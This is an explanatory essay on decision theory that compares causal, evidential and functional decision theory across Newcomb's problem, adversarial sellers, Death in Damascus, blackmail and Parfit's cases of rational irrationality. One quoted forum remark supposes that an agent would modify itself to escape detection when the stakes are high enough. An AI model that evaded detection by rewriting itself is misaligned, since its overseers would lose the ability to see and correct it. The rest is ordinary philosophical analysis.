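# Should a rational agent change its decision theory when it expects to face adversarial predictors?

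## Why might a rational agent want a different decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and preferences and chooses one of its options. Philosophers have defended several such rules, which agree on most everyday choices. They disagree when the agent faces a predictor, a party that has forecast the agent's choice, or worked out which rule the agent follows, and acts on that knowledge. A predictor is adversarial if it uses its forecast to make the agent worse off.

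Let T be any decision theory that tells an agent to bring about the best outcome it can. Suppose a reliable predictor ruins everyone who follows T and leaves everyone else alone. An agent that follows T and sees the predictor coming would get a better outcome by dropping T than by keeping it, so T seems to recommend its own abandonment.

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a case in which an agent would benefit from changing how it decides. A superintelligent being offers the agent a choice between box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill the agent's three-year-old daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. The being can read the agent's thoughts, so taking box A in order to save her does not count. The agent must choose without weighing consequences. A human probably could not do this, but a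 machine with access to its own source code could save the daughter by adding a temporary exception: for one hour on one date, take the box whose label comes first alphabetically, without calculating anything. Yudkowsky says he would think poorly of any decision procedure that did not make the change.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

The theories in this dispute all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act:

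$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \text{ if } a)\, U(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an act, the *o* terms are the possible outcomes, *P* is probability and *U* is utility. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. Nobody disputes that this probability should depend on the act, but decision theorists disagree about what else should.

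On evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has performed the act:

$$EU_{EDT}(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \mid a)\, U(o_j)$$

An evidential agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed.

Causal decision theory (CDT) answers the complaint that an act can be good news about something it does not affect. In the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion both makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion the rate is 1%. Refraining from smoking is good news and prevents nothing. An agent following the standard version of EDT gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 to it for the sake of that news, while a causal agent smokes. The causal formula replaces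 the conditional probability with an intervention:

$$EU_{CDT}(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \mid do(a))\, U(o_j)$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It means setting the act directly, updating everything the act causes, and leaving the rest of the world unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, move the intervention one step back. They regard an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, and point out that other systems may compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them. A predictor who forecasts an agent by building an accurate model of it has, in effect, a second calculator. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever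 anything computes it, including inside the predictor's model:

$$EU_{FDT}(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \mid do(F = a))\, U(o_j)$$

*F* is the output of the agent's own decision function in the situation at hand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the theory, summarizes it in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017): the agent picks the output with the best effects across every instance of its algorithm.

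FDT's formula is less well-founded than CDT's. If a function gives one output for a certain input, it logically could not have given another, so an FDT agent has to reason about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. In their worked examples, they give the agent a correct map of what depends on what.

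In updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative, the agent chooses the plan that looks best before it has observed anything, then takes the action the plan specifies for what it observes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which these formulas give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. She can no longer change the contents. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

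| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an evidential agent, the choice is strong evidence about what the predictor did. Treating dollars as utility, the two sums are:

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000 \quad \text{(one box)}$$

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000 \quad \text{(both boxes)}$$

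So it takes one box. By the same calculation, it would take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%, far less than the 99% assumed here.

A causal agent compares its options within each column of the table, because nothing it does now can alter the contents of box B. If it assigns probability *p* to the box being full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument too, so box B is nearly always empty, and causal agents typically get $1,000.

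A functional agent calculates the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the evidential agent, but for a different reason. When it imagines its decision function giving the output "one box", it imagines the predictor's model of that function giving the same output. It still smokes in the lesion case, because a lesion contains no model of anybody's decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this combination because earlier writers had treated the two problems as having the same structure, so that an agent had to either one-box and not smoke or two-box and smoke.

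### Binding a choice and replacing a rule

A causal agent takes both boxes when it faces them, but it would accept a binding commitment to take only box B if the commitment took effect before the predictor made her forecast. Signing would cause her to expect one-boxing, and so cause the money to be there. If she is 99% accurate either way, the agent can expect $990,000 with the commitment and $11,000 without it, so by purely causal reasoning it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to sign. The same agent would decline a commitment not to smoke in the lesion problem, because no promise about smoking will affect a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take this contrast to show that the difference between a predictor and a lesion matters to choice, even for an agent that thinks only about causes.

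Such a commitment is a precommitment, an earlier step that fixes a later choice or penalizes departing from it. The familiar example is Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to change what he wants. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem expects no such change, since it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 today and will still prefer it tomorrow. It binds itself in order to influence the predictor's move, so a causal theorist can deny, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, that the agent's preferences reverse.

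A precommitment fixes one choice (or a specified set of choices) and leaves the agent's decision procedure alone, whereas self-modification replaces the procedure that produces all of its choices. A causal agent that has bound itself to one-box on Tuesday is still a causal agent on Wednesday. The distinction isn't always sharp. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent that rewrites its procedure to read "maximise causal consequences, unless facing Newcomb's problem, in which case take only box B", which has the same effect as a single precommitment. A participant in the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* points out that deciding to follow FDT is itself an act with causal effects, if the agent decides early enough. The participant asks why a hypothetical should allow a causal agent to bind itself that way but not in others.

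Precommitting and adopting a new decision rule still differ in practice. To precommit, an agent has to know roughly which problem is coming, and doing so may require it to give something up. Precommitment doesn't help an agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already on the table. A new rule can cover problems that nobody listed in advance, but the agent must also follow it in cases where the old rule worked well.

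### What the predictor responds to

Whether a precommitment is enough depends on what the predictor is predicting. In Newcomb's problem, she predicts the agent's choice. She fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, whether it decides by EDT, FDT or some arbitrary rule. An agent can therefore get box B filled without changing its decision theory, provided it can bind itself to take only that box.

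Yudkowsky describes another kind of predictor. Let Q be a decision theory whose followers take one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who hates Q-agents inspects an agent before it chooses. If the agent follows Q, she leaves box B empty. Otherwise, she puts $1,000,000 in it. Every agent, including Q-agents, then takes both boxes, because leaving box A behind gains nothing. The Q-agents still end up $1,000,000 poorer than other agents. This predictor is a procedure-punisher, meaning that she harms agents for the decision theory they follow, whatever they choose.

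With this predictor, box B would be empty whether Quenya bound herself to one-box, to two-box or to leave the room. Only a change to her decision procedure, made before seven o'clock, would affect what the predictor finds. The bare puzzle is therefore most acute with procedure-punishers, because an agent cannot protect itself by giving way on a single choice.

It is not always clear whether a predictor is responding to an agent's choice or to how the agent chooses. In a footnote to Nozick's original text, the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin, so she responds partly to how the agent chooses. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what the agent *would* do in Newcomb's problem and puts the million in the box only for those who would take both. Followers of FDT do worse there than followers of CDT. The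 demon is responding to a choice, but one from a different problem that the agent may never face. Schwarz sees no reason to think this case more far-fetched than Newcomb's own.

### Switching, acting afterwards, and blaming the theory

The puzzle combines three separate questions: whether it is rational to switch theories, whether it is rational to act on the new theory afterwards, and whether the case counts against the old theory. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another, and much of the literature consists of such mixed answers.

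It is largely agreed that a rational agent may want to switch decision theories if two conditions hold. First, it must be able to switch before the predictor inspects it, since a causal agent gains nothing by switching afterward. Second, it must care more about outcomes than about its own way of thinking. Yudkowsky recalls that Isaac Asimov said he would take only box A, and uses this to imagine an agent so proud of its rationality that no sum could induce it to reason differently. That agent would keep its theory under any threat because it values the theory itself immensely, which tells us little about the theory's merits. For other agents, changing their decision procedure is an act like any other, with consequences to weigh. Those consequences are hard to weigh in general. Yudkowsky, writing in 2010, knew of no formal way to compute the expected utility of one abstract decision procedure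 against another, so the argument has to proceed problem by problem.

How the agent should act after switching is much more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reconciling position on which cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational, although one-boxing itself is not. A causal theorist who takes this position assesses an act given the agent's circumstances at the time. Once the boxes are on the table, taking both is the better act, even for an agent that was wise to make itself incapable of doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this split, arguing that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Heighn goes further in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* and holds that which type of agent to be and which choice to make in a given problem are the same question.

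That equivalence has some appeal when the predictor tracks choices, because the type of agent one wants to be is then just the type that makes a certain choice. It helps less with procedure-punishers. When a predictor punishes Q-agents, the wise act is to take both boxes. Q-agents do this and still end up worse off, so knowing which act is wise does not settle which theory one should want to have.

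The forum essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes dividing the question between two subjects. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how agents should bind their future selves to choices that will be irrational when the time comes. FDT and UDT would then be theories of what to commit to, and their dispute with CDT would be largely about the word "rational". The essay does not ultimately treat this as the best framing, but it shows how much the two sides agree. Both would make the commitment in advance, and they differ over whether to call someone who keeps it rational.

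The puzzle alone cannot discredit T, because T was only a placeholder. A commenter in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, observes that for any decision theory, one can construct an agent bent on harming its followers. The commenter adds that a follower of FDT would modify itself to escape detection if the stakes were high enough. If being a possible target refuted a theory, every theory would be refuted. Yudkowsky agrees about the alphabetical boxes. He thinks it is rational to rewrite oneself to save the daughter, and he does not think the rewrite reflects badly on the practice of weighing consequences.

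A decision theory is reflectively stable if it does not recommend its own replacement when given the chance. Causal decision theory (CDT) is not, because an agent that follows it and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would prefer to use another procedure. The procedure it would choose is called Son-of-CDT, which is different from functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares regard this instability as a serious mark against CDT. They count it in a theory's favor that it can be used to identify its own flaws, but they consider a theory that recommends its own abandonment a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

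The causal theorist's best answer comes from the philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes. Joyce has a two-boxer, Rachel, talk to a one-boxer, Irene. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, since that type gets rich, but denies that this makes Irene's choice sensible. She envies Irene's full box, and if she had been given a full box herself, she would have taken the extra $1,000 too. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had made the same defence in 1978, arguing that irrational people will be rich if somebody is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality.

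Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor does not penalize causal reasoners as such, and would pay Rachel the million if she predictably took one box for any reason. The charge against CDT depends on whether this makes her test fair, unlike the cases involving the alphabetical boxes and the hatred of Q-agents.

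## How can a predictor turn an agent's own reasoning against it?

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent misses out on a million dollars but never ends up with less than it brought. Its defenders can say that it had poor options and made the best of them. That defense is harder to make for an agent that accepts a losing deal when it could have walked away at no cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct such a deal in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. Newcomb's problem may never be set up in real life, but they add that predictors who can profit from an agent's decision theory have a motive to seek that agent out.

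### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller cannot predict.

Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left that box empty. The buyer's average result is therefore a loss:

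$$0.25 \times \$3 - \$1 = -\$0.25$$

An evidential agent makes this calculation and buys nothing. A functional agent also buys nothing, because it imagines the seller's prediction changing along with its own decision.

A causal agent can't use the 25% figure. That is the probability of finding money in a box given that the agent takes it, and taking a box does not remove money from it. The agent needs the probability that the box contains money before it treats its own choice as evidence. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities it assigns to the seller having predicted no purchase, a purchase of B1 and a purchase of B2. Each box contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would take that box, so:

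$$P(\text{money in B1}) = p_0 + p_2, \qquad P(\text{money in B2}) = p_0 + p_1$$

Since *p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. They can't both be below one half. The expected profit on at least one of the boxes is therefore at least

$$0.5 \times \$3 - \$1 = \$0.50$$

This holds whatever probabilities the agent assigns, so it always finds a box worth buying. It regrets buying it immediately, because its purchase is evidence about the prediction, and it now agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

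The seller only needs to predict better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes. For example, if she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3, a causal buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

A causal theorist might reply that a competent agent would be impossible to predict even this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, where players have every reason to be unpredictable but mostly don't manage it. One online program had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a computer program that chooses deterministically, a seller who has its source code can predict its choice. Giving the buyer a coin to toss isn't enough to fix this. An orthodox causal agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking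 the box that looks better, so it won't toss the coin if it breaks ties alphabetically. If the seller can see when the buyer tosses a coin, she can respond by emptying both boxes, which gives even a causal agent a reason not to toss.

Schwarz gives a better reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denying that CDT, properly understood, tells anyone to buy a box. The argument above uses the agent's beliefs before it has made up its mind. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a choice must have the highest expected utility by the agent's beliefs at the time of choosing. An agent about to take B1 has become confident that B1 is empty, so B2 looks better. An agent about to take B2 has become confident that B2 is empty, so B1 looks better. An agent about to take neither should think both are probably full, so buying looks attractive. None of the three options is stable, so the agent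 should remain undecided until something other than deliberation breaks the tie.

If the seller can't foresee how the tie will break, this agent does well. When she can only guess between the two boxes, it makes 50 cents on average, while an evidential agent makes nothing. If she can foresee the tie-break, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he has some sympathy for the view that rationality doesn't settle what to do here.

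Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar requirement, called ratifiability, which requires that an option still look best to an agent that knows it will take it. They object that this requirement gives no answer for agents that expect to be somewhat predictable, and that a decision theory should work for such agents. They are more hopeful about a version of CDT that uses several probability distributions at once and judges each option by the worst of them. B1 and B2 are then each judged by a distribution on which that box is probably empty, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The Adversarial Offer is therefore strong evidence against orthodox CDT, but it does not show that every theory that two-boxes will lose money.

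### Paying to avoid the offer

The seller can also turn the average loss into a certain one. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

A causal agent pays the 20 cents on Monday because it forecasts its own choice on Tuesday as it would any other event. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so losing 20 cents is better. Yet it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. An evidential agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem is the choice CDT makes then.

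This gives a causal agent a motive to change how it decides. On Monday, it should be willing to pay up to 25 cents for a guarantee that its Tuesday self will decline both boxes. If it could adopt any rule before Sunday's prediction, it would want one that declines, since the seller would probably foresee any purchase. On Monday the contents are already fixed, so by causal reasoning it would do even better with a rule that buys whichever box it then thinks is more likely to be full, although that rule loses money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same limitation in "policy-CDT", a modified theory that evaluates whole plans. It saves the 20 cents but can still buy a box.

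Causal theorists can defend changing their advice in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has made her prediction, because a commitment can no longer affect the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The agent's perspective changes only because it now faces Tuesday's choice.

Schwarz thinks this difference is relevant, because an agent controls only its present choice. He defends the point in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which discusses Newcomb Insurance, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet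 on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time it bets, the agent is confident in the predictor, so it bets "right". But taking one box and betting "right" is worse in both columns than taking both boxes and betting "wrong", and taking both boxes and betting "right" is worse in both than taking one box and betting "wrong". Ahmed argues that causal theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they refuse any act they know to be worse than some identifiable alternative. He thinks they have no good reason to apply this principle to single acts but not to sequences of acts.

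Schwarz answers that, under the principle, an agent should make the most of what it controls and treat its own later choices as it would treat somebody else's. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma also produce a worse combination of choices than they could have, and on the causal view neither has made a mistake. This is a good answer to Newcomb Insurance, partly because little is at stake there. An agent that takes one box and bets "right" nearly always leaves with $125.

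Schwarz discusses a case by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow in which a causal agent's choices lose it money. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it will keep A, then A probably contains nothing and B contains $100. If it will swap, A probably contains the debt and B contains nothing. Either way B is $100 better, so a causal agent pays $60 to swap and ends up with an empty box. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

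Remaining undecided doesn't help, because swapping looks better whatever the agent expects to do. Schwarz instead compares the case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor put a debt in the causal agent's box because she expected it to swap, and swapping was then its best remaining move. He grants that the loss is avoidable and that evidential agents avoid it. Even if he is right that swapping is rational, a causal agent that expected to meet this predictor every week would have a good causal reason to stop being an agent that swaps.

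### Death in Damascus

In a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to meet him. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and fleeing costs $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to stay thinks Death is in Damascus, so it wants to flee, but once it expects to flee, it thinks Death is in Aleppo and wants to stay.

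Joyce proposes that such an agent should deliberate until its options look equally good. Let *q* be the probability that Death is in Damascus, and count the $1,000 as money the agent keeps by staying. Then:

$$EU(\text{stay}) = (1-q) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{flee}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

The two options are each worth $500,500 when *q* is 0.5005. The agent breaks the tie by a process that Death can predict but the agent cannot, so the agent dies anyway.

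Now suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict how it will land, so an agent that lets it choose the city has a real 50% chance of survival. By the causal calculation, using the coin is worth

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000 - 1 = 500{,}499$$

This is a dollar less than the $500,500 it already expects, so it declines. For any other value of *q*, the agent expects more than $500,500 from one of the cities, so no belief about Death's location would persuade it to buy the coin. The agent knows that it will die without the coin, but it cannot use that fact when comparing its options.

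Ahmed made a similar argument in *Dicing with Death* (2014). Lu sets it out in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends CDT. In Lu's account, survival is worth 10 and the coin costs a small fee. The causal values of the two cities must add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. Essentially the same reasoning makes one of the seller's boxes look profitable.

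The same false hope of survival can cost the agent money directly. The Alignment Forum's page on *Death in Damascus* adds a bookie who sells a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. The agent must decide whether to buy it at the same time as it chooses a city. If the agent is nearly certain that Death is in Damascus, it thinks fleeing gives a 99.99% chance of survival, so it flees and buys a worthless ticket. Even if it put its chance of survival at 50%, the ticket would seem to be worth $5.50.

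The forum note *Dutch-Booking CDT* extends this trick to other decisions in which an agent's causal and evidential expectations differ. When an agent bets and acts at the same time, it values the bet by its causal expectations. After acting, but before observing anything new, it treats its act as evidence and values the same bet differently. A bookie can profit from the difference. In the Damascus case, he could sell the ticket for $5 and buy it back for a cent once the agent had chosen its city.

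Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, replies that Ahmed's argument neglects how a causal agent's beliefs change as it deliberates. As it leans toward one city, the other looks better, so it can't settle on either. He then asks which events Death can predict: the coin toss, the process that breaks the tie when the agent remains undecided, both or neither. With survival worth 10 and a fee of *d* for the coin, he gives these average payoffs as a first estimate:

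| Death can predict | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in two of the four versions, because its own indecision acts as a free lottery. Ahmed's objection depends on Death predicting the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz argues that CDT recommends neither indecision nor the coin in that version. An undecided agent can be certain that it will die, and would prefer any of its options. An agent certain to toss the coin would think that going straight to Aleppo gave it the same chance of survival for free. CDT therefore permits nothing, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward".

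Schwarz defends this result by imagining that tossing the coin would mean losing both arms. An agent confident that it would toss the coin could then reasonably think it better to set off for Aleppo with its arms intact, which makes the coin look less obviously right. But he also suggests that when no option is stable, a theory could add a rule for ranking the unstable ones, and by his measure using the coin ranks highest. The theory would then give the answer Ahmed wanted, but only because of the added rule.

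Lu instead questions the story, because Death's power to predict people is hard to reconcile with a coin he cannot predict. The case therefore needs some explanation of how he predicts people. Lu argues that, given such an explanation, the intuition in favor of the coin becomes doubtful, and a causal theorist may be entitled to accept the counterintuitive advice. This argument has some force against Ahmed's case but less against the Adversarial Offer, which requires only a seller with slightly better than even accuracy.

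A causal theorist could also look for a theory whose advice does not change as the agent decides. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow is sympathetic to this search and argues that a permission that disappears whenever someone uses it is not genuine. One stable theory counts an option as rational if the agent could give it a positive probability of being chosen while every option with a positive probability maximizes expected value.

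Gallow proves that any such repair conflicts with the Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when an agent's choice has no effect on whether some event happens, and two options are equally rational if it does not happen. The agent can then compare the options by supposing that the event does happen. Orthodox CDT satisfies this principle, but no stable theory does, given modest assumptions (for example, that it is irrational to choose an option that is bound to turn out worse than every alternative). A causal theorist must therefore either accept unstable advice or give up a principle that many people find obvious.

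### Evidential blackmail

Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that both CDT and EDT face counterexamples, even though an evidential agent refuses the seller's boxes and buys the random coin. A predictor can exploit an evidential agent by controlling when it receives good news.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. It believes that there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest has the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

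- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay when it gets the message;
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The message explains this rule but does not reveal which of the two is true.

An evidential agent that receives the message considers what each act would tell it. If it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. But the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The agent's policy affects only when the message arrives:

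| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No message, loses $150 million | Message, pays $100 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing |

In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

$$0.004 \times 150 + 0.996 \times 100 = 100.2 \quad \text{(would pay)}$$

$$0.004 \times 150 + 0.996 \times 0 = 0.6 \quad \text{(would refuse)}$$

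An agent disposed to pay loses $99.6 million more on average than one that refuses, and paying doesn't prevent the damage. Agents that follow causal or functional decision theory both refuse, but a causal agent does pay in mechanical blackmail, a related threat in which paying prevents the damage.

Defenders of EDT have two standard ways of dealing with misleading correlations. Ellery Eells's "tickle defense" says that an agent with enough self-knowledge already has whatever evidence its act would provide. A smoker who notices her own craving learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Under the other approach, ratification, the agent evaluates its options on the assumption that it has already decided. Yudkowsky and Soares show that neither works against a smaller version of the blackmail, with a $1,000 demand and a rumored $1,000,000 termite infestation. Even an evidential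 agent with perfect self-knowledge pays, and it still pays if it already knows that it will. It avoids paying only if it is certain that it will refuse, in which case EDT cannot evaluate paying at all. The tickle defense also has trouble in other cases, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) concludes that it needs further work to fully reconcile EDT with causal decision theory.

An evidential theorist can still defend paying as the right response to the message, because among agents that receive it, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. The comparison is accurate but misleading, because it leaves out the refusers who never receive the message. They are the majority, since the researcher writes to refusers only when there is a scandal.

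The evidential theorist may also accept that the agent's preferences change and argue that they should. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this defense for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and they note that the termite case involves the same inconsistency. Before an evidential agent sees the boxes, a commitment to take only one is good news about what they contain. Once it has seen them, it learns nothing more from the commitment, so it takes both. Likewise, before the message arrives, a commitment to refuse is excellent news, because it means the agent probably won't receive a message or suffer a scandal. An evidential agent should be willing to pay up to $99.6 million for that commitment, or for a new decision theory with the same effect.

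An evidential agent has longer to change its decision theory than a causal agent has in Newcomb's problem. The causal agent must change before the predictor makes her prediction. The evidential agent can still benefit, by its own reckoning, from changing after the researcher has made her prediction, because a perfect predictor will have foreseen the change. But it must change before the message arrives. After that, refusing to pay would be evidence of a scandal, so EDT would recommend paying rather than adopting a theory that recommends refusing.

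## Can it be rational to make oneself act irrationally?

A causal agent that binds itself to take one box, or an evidential agent that adopts a rule of refusing blackmail, will later do something that is a mistake under its original theory. The question of whether such an act is rational is older than the literature on Newcomb's problem, and it arises even when the predictor is only an opponent who is fairly good at reading people.

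### Schelling on commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how a bargainer can gain by limiting his own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $16,000 to anyone else. The buyer and the seller would both accept any price in between, but each can hold out for a better one. The buyer now makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying the house for $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total, so he would refuse. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can do no better than accept $16,000.

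The buyer acts rationally at every stage. His bet changes what his later options cost, so refusing to pay $17,000 becomes his best choice by ordinary standards. But Schelling also noticed that a bargainer can gain by being unreasonable. In his example, a man who threatens to stab himself on somebody's porch unless the owner gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

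Schelling's readers found the same advantage in international affairs. Kavka (1978) notes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that a small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. The small country benefits from this disposition even though it would have no good reason to fight after an invasion, since it has no side bet that would make fighting worthwhile.

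### Parfit's robber

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) built the best-known example of this kind out of Schelling's ideas. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, but the robber says that in five minutes he will start shooting the man's children, one by one. Opening the safe wouldn't protect the family, because they could describe the robber's car, which gives him a reason to kill them all.

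The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the man says he is in agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no condition to write down the robber's number plate, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit judges that the man was rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence, a combination he calls "rational irrationality". He uses the case to reject a principle that many people find natural: if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. While the robber is in the house, the man's madness meets both conditions, but acting on it is still irrational.

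One could object that a drugged man hardly acts at all, but Parfit has another case that avoids this objection. Kate is a writer who believes that only happiness is good for her. Her strongest desire is to write good books, which makes her work rewarding but also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. If this desire were weaker, she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, which would be worse for her. So Kate often freely does what she believes is worse for her, and by her own standards it would be irrational to make herself stop.

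Parfit's stranded driver comes closest to facing a predictor. His car has broken down in the desert at midnight, and he promises a passing stranger a large reward for driving him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows now that he wouldn't pay. The stranger can see this in his face, and the driver spends the night in the desert. He can't simply decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. He would first have to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

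On the theory Parfit examines, each person has most reason to do whatever is best for themselves. The theory seems to have served the driver badly, but Parfit denies that it fails by its own standards. Under it, the driver should become trustworthy if he can. If he could have changed but didn't, he failed to follow the theory and can't blame it for the result, just as a patient who ignores advice to move to a healthier climate can't blame the doctor. Causal decision theorists can give the same defense when Yudkowsky and Soares object that their theory recommends its own replacement. The defense is weaker when the agent had no chance to change before the predictor examined it.

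### Can a rational agent form the intention?

Parfit's man could take a drug to make himself irrational. An agent without such a drug would have to resolve to act irrationally, and Kavka argues that a rational agent may be unable to do this.

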